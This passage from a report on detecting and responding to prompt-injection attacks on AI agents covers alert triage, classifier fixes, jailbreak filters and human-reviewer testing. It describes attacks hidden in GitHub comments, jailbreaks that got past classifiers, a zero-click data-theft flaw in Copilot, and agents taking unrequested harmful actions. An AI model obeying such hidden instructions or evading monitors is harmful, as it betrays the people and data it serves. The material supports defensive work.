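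The attacks found so far are also fairly weak. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When software removed hidden comments before the models read the text, none of the attacks worked. This safeguard is deterministic and takes little compute, but it would disrupt projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. Such comments made up two-thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI in that dataset.

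These low rates can help an organisation estimate how many attacks to expect from strangers who aren't targeting it, but they are a poor guide for a company whose data is worth a determined attacker's time.

### Sorting alerts before people see them

A second automated check can make the 5,000 alerts manageable. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real attacks and clears 98% of the false alarms. People then review about 109 alerts, eight or nine of them real, which takes about nine hours instead of 417. But the whole system then misses 14.5% of attacks instead of 10%.

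Nakibly and Babo's search worked similarly. Ordinary software first picked out the 3.4% of items that contained hidden text. A fast language model screened these, and a stronger one re-examined the flagged items using extra information, such as the project's name. The researchers then checked whether the text came from a project's own template and reviewed the remaining items by hand. Without the template check, they would have blamed the wrong author in 60% of the cases the models had confirmed.

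A language model that reviews alerts also reads the attacker's text, so, like CaMeL's quarantined model, it needs to have no tools and to answer in a fixed format. People should also check a random sample of the alerts it clears, because otherwise nobody will know how many attacks it is dismissing.

Reviewers need to prioritise the remaining alerts. When Anthropic reviewed its flagged sessions, it rated each one for harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On its ten-point harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A reviewer could start with seriously harmful actions that nobody requested.

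For the most serious alerts, the system should hold the action until a person has decided whether to allow it. An alert about a payment, for example, is of little use once the money has gone. People can review a suspicious summary later if no one is about to act on it.

### From the first attack to a fix

Once reviewers confirm an attack, they need to find out what the agent did, who else received the same text and whether the attack still works. They can then use the attack to improve the defences.

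*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how quickly a filter could learn from a few examples of a new jailbreak. In the best method, a language model wrote many variations on each example, and the researchers retrained the filter on them. With one example of each type of jailbreak, this reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. The method still depends on somebody noticing each new type of jailbreak.

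In a more recent two-week trial, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set, which Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because a fix can make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch, developers should rerun old attacks after every fix.

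A fast fix doesn't help much if detection is slow:

attacks before the fix = attacks per day × (days to detect + days to fix)

If the company with 20 hijackings a month needs 60 days to notice them and two more days to fix the weakness, about 41 hijackings will occur before the fix is in place. Halving the detection time would prevent 20 of these, while halving the time to fix the weakness would prevent fewer than one.

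Outside researchers can find a weakness before an attacker uses it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an attacker steal company data by sending an email that the victim didn't need to open. Researchers at Aim Security reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before they published the details in June 2025. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, so the case doesn't show how long it takes to detect an attack. Nakibly and Babo's findings don't show this either, because the date of a bug report doesn't establish when the project's maintainers noticed the text hidden in it.

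Bug bounties pay outsiders for reports like Aim Security's. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety if finding a flaw costs more than the reward. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for two leading models would cost at least $14,000, so small rewards will probably attract few serious attempts.

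### Testing the people

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting harmless attacks among their normal work. Anthropic's experiment is a good model for approval prompts, because it changed only the text on the screen and approving the dangerous command did nothing. To test monitoring, the organisation can put a marked document among the system's ordinary inputs, which tests the filter, the sorting and the reviewers together. It should measure four things:

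- **Detection rate:** the share of planted attacks that people stop or report, with separate figures for the start and end of a shift.
- **False rejections:** the share of legitimate requests that people refuse. A reviewer who refuses everything will have a perfect detection rate.
- **Delay:** the time from the attack's arrival to the first human response, and then to containment. Attacks that nobody finds must stay in the results as misses.
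- **Workload:** the number of prompts or alerts per person, the time each one takes, and how demanding people find the work.

Reviewers' confidence cannot replace these measurements. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a mistake the automatic checks did not catch. They fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed it. These were programming errors, and an attacker would probably hide the problem more carefully.

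The same experiment suggests that the effect of a reminder may not last. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is a reason to spread planted attacks over weeks instead of running one exercise a year.

Planted attacks should also be rare, because reviewers who expect them will be more alert than usual. If 50 people each answer 100 prompts a day and one prompt in 1,000 is a test, the organisation will have 100 results after 20 working days. If the reviewers catch 14 of those, the true detection rate is probably between 8% and 22%. That is precise enough to show that approval is a weak safeguard, but not to compare reviewers, who will each have seen only about two tests.
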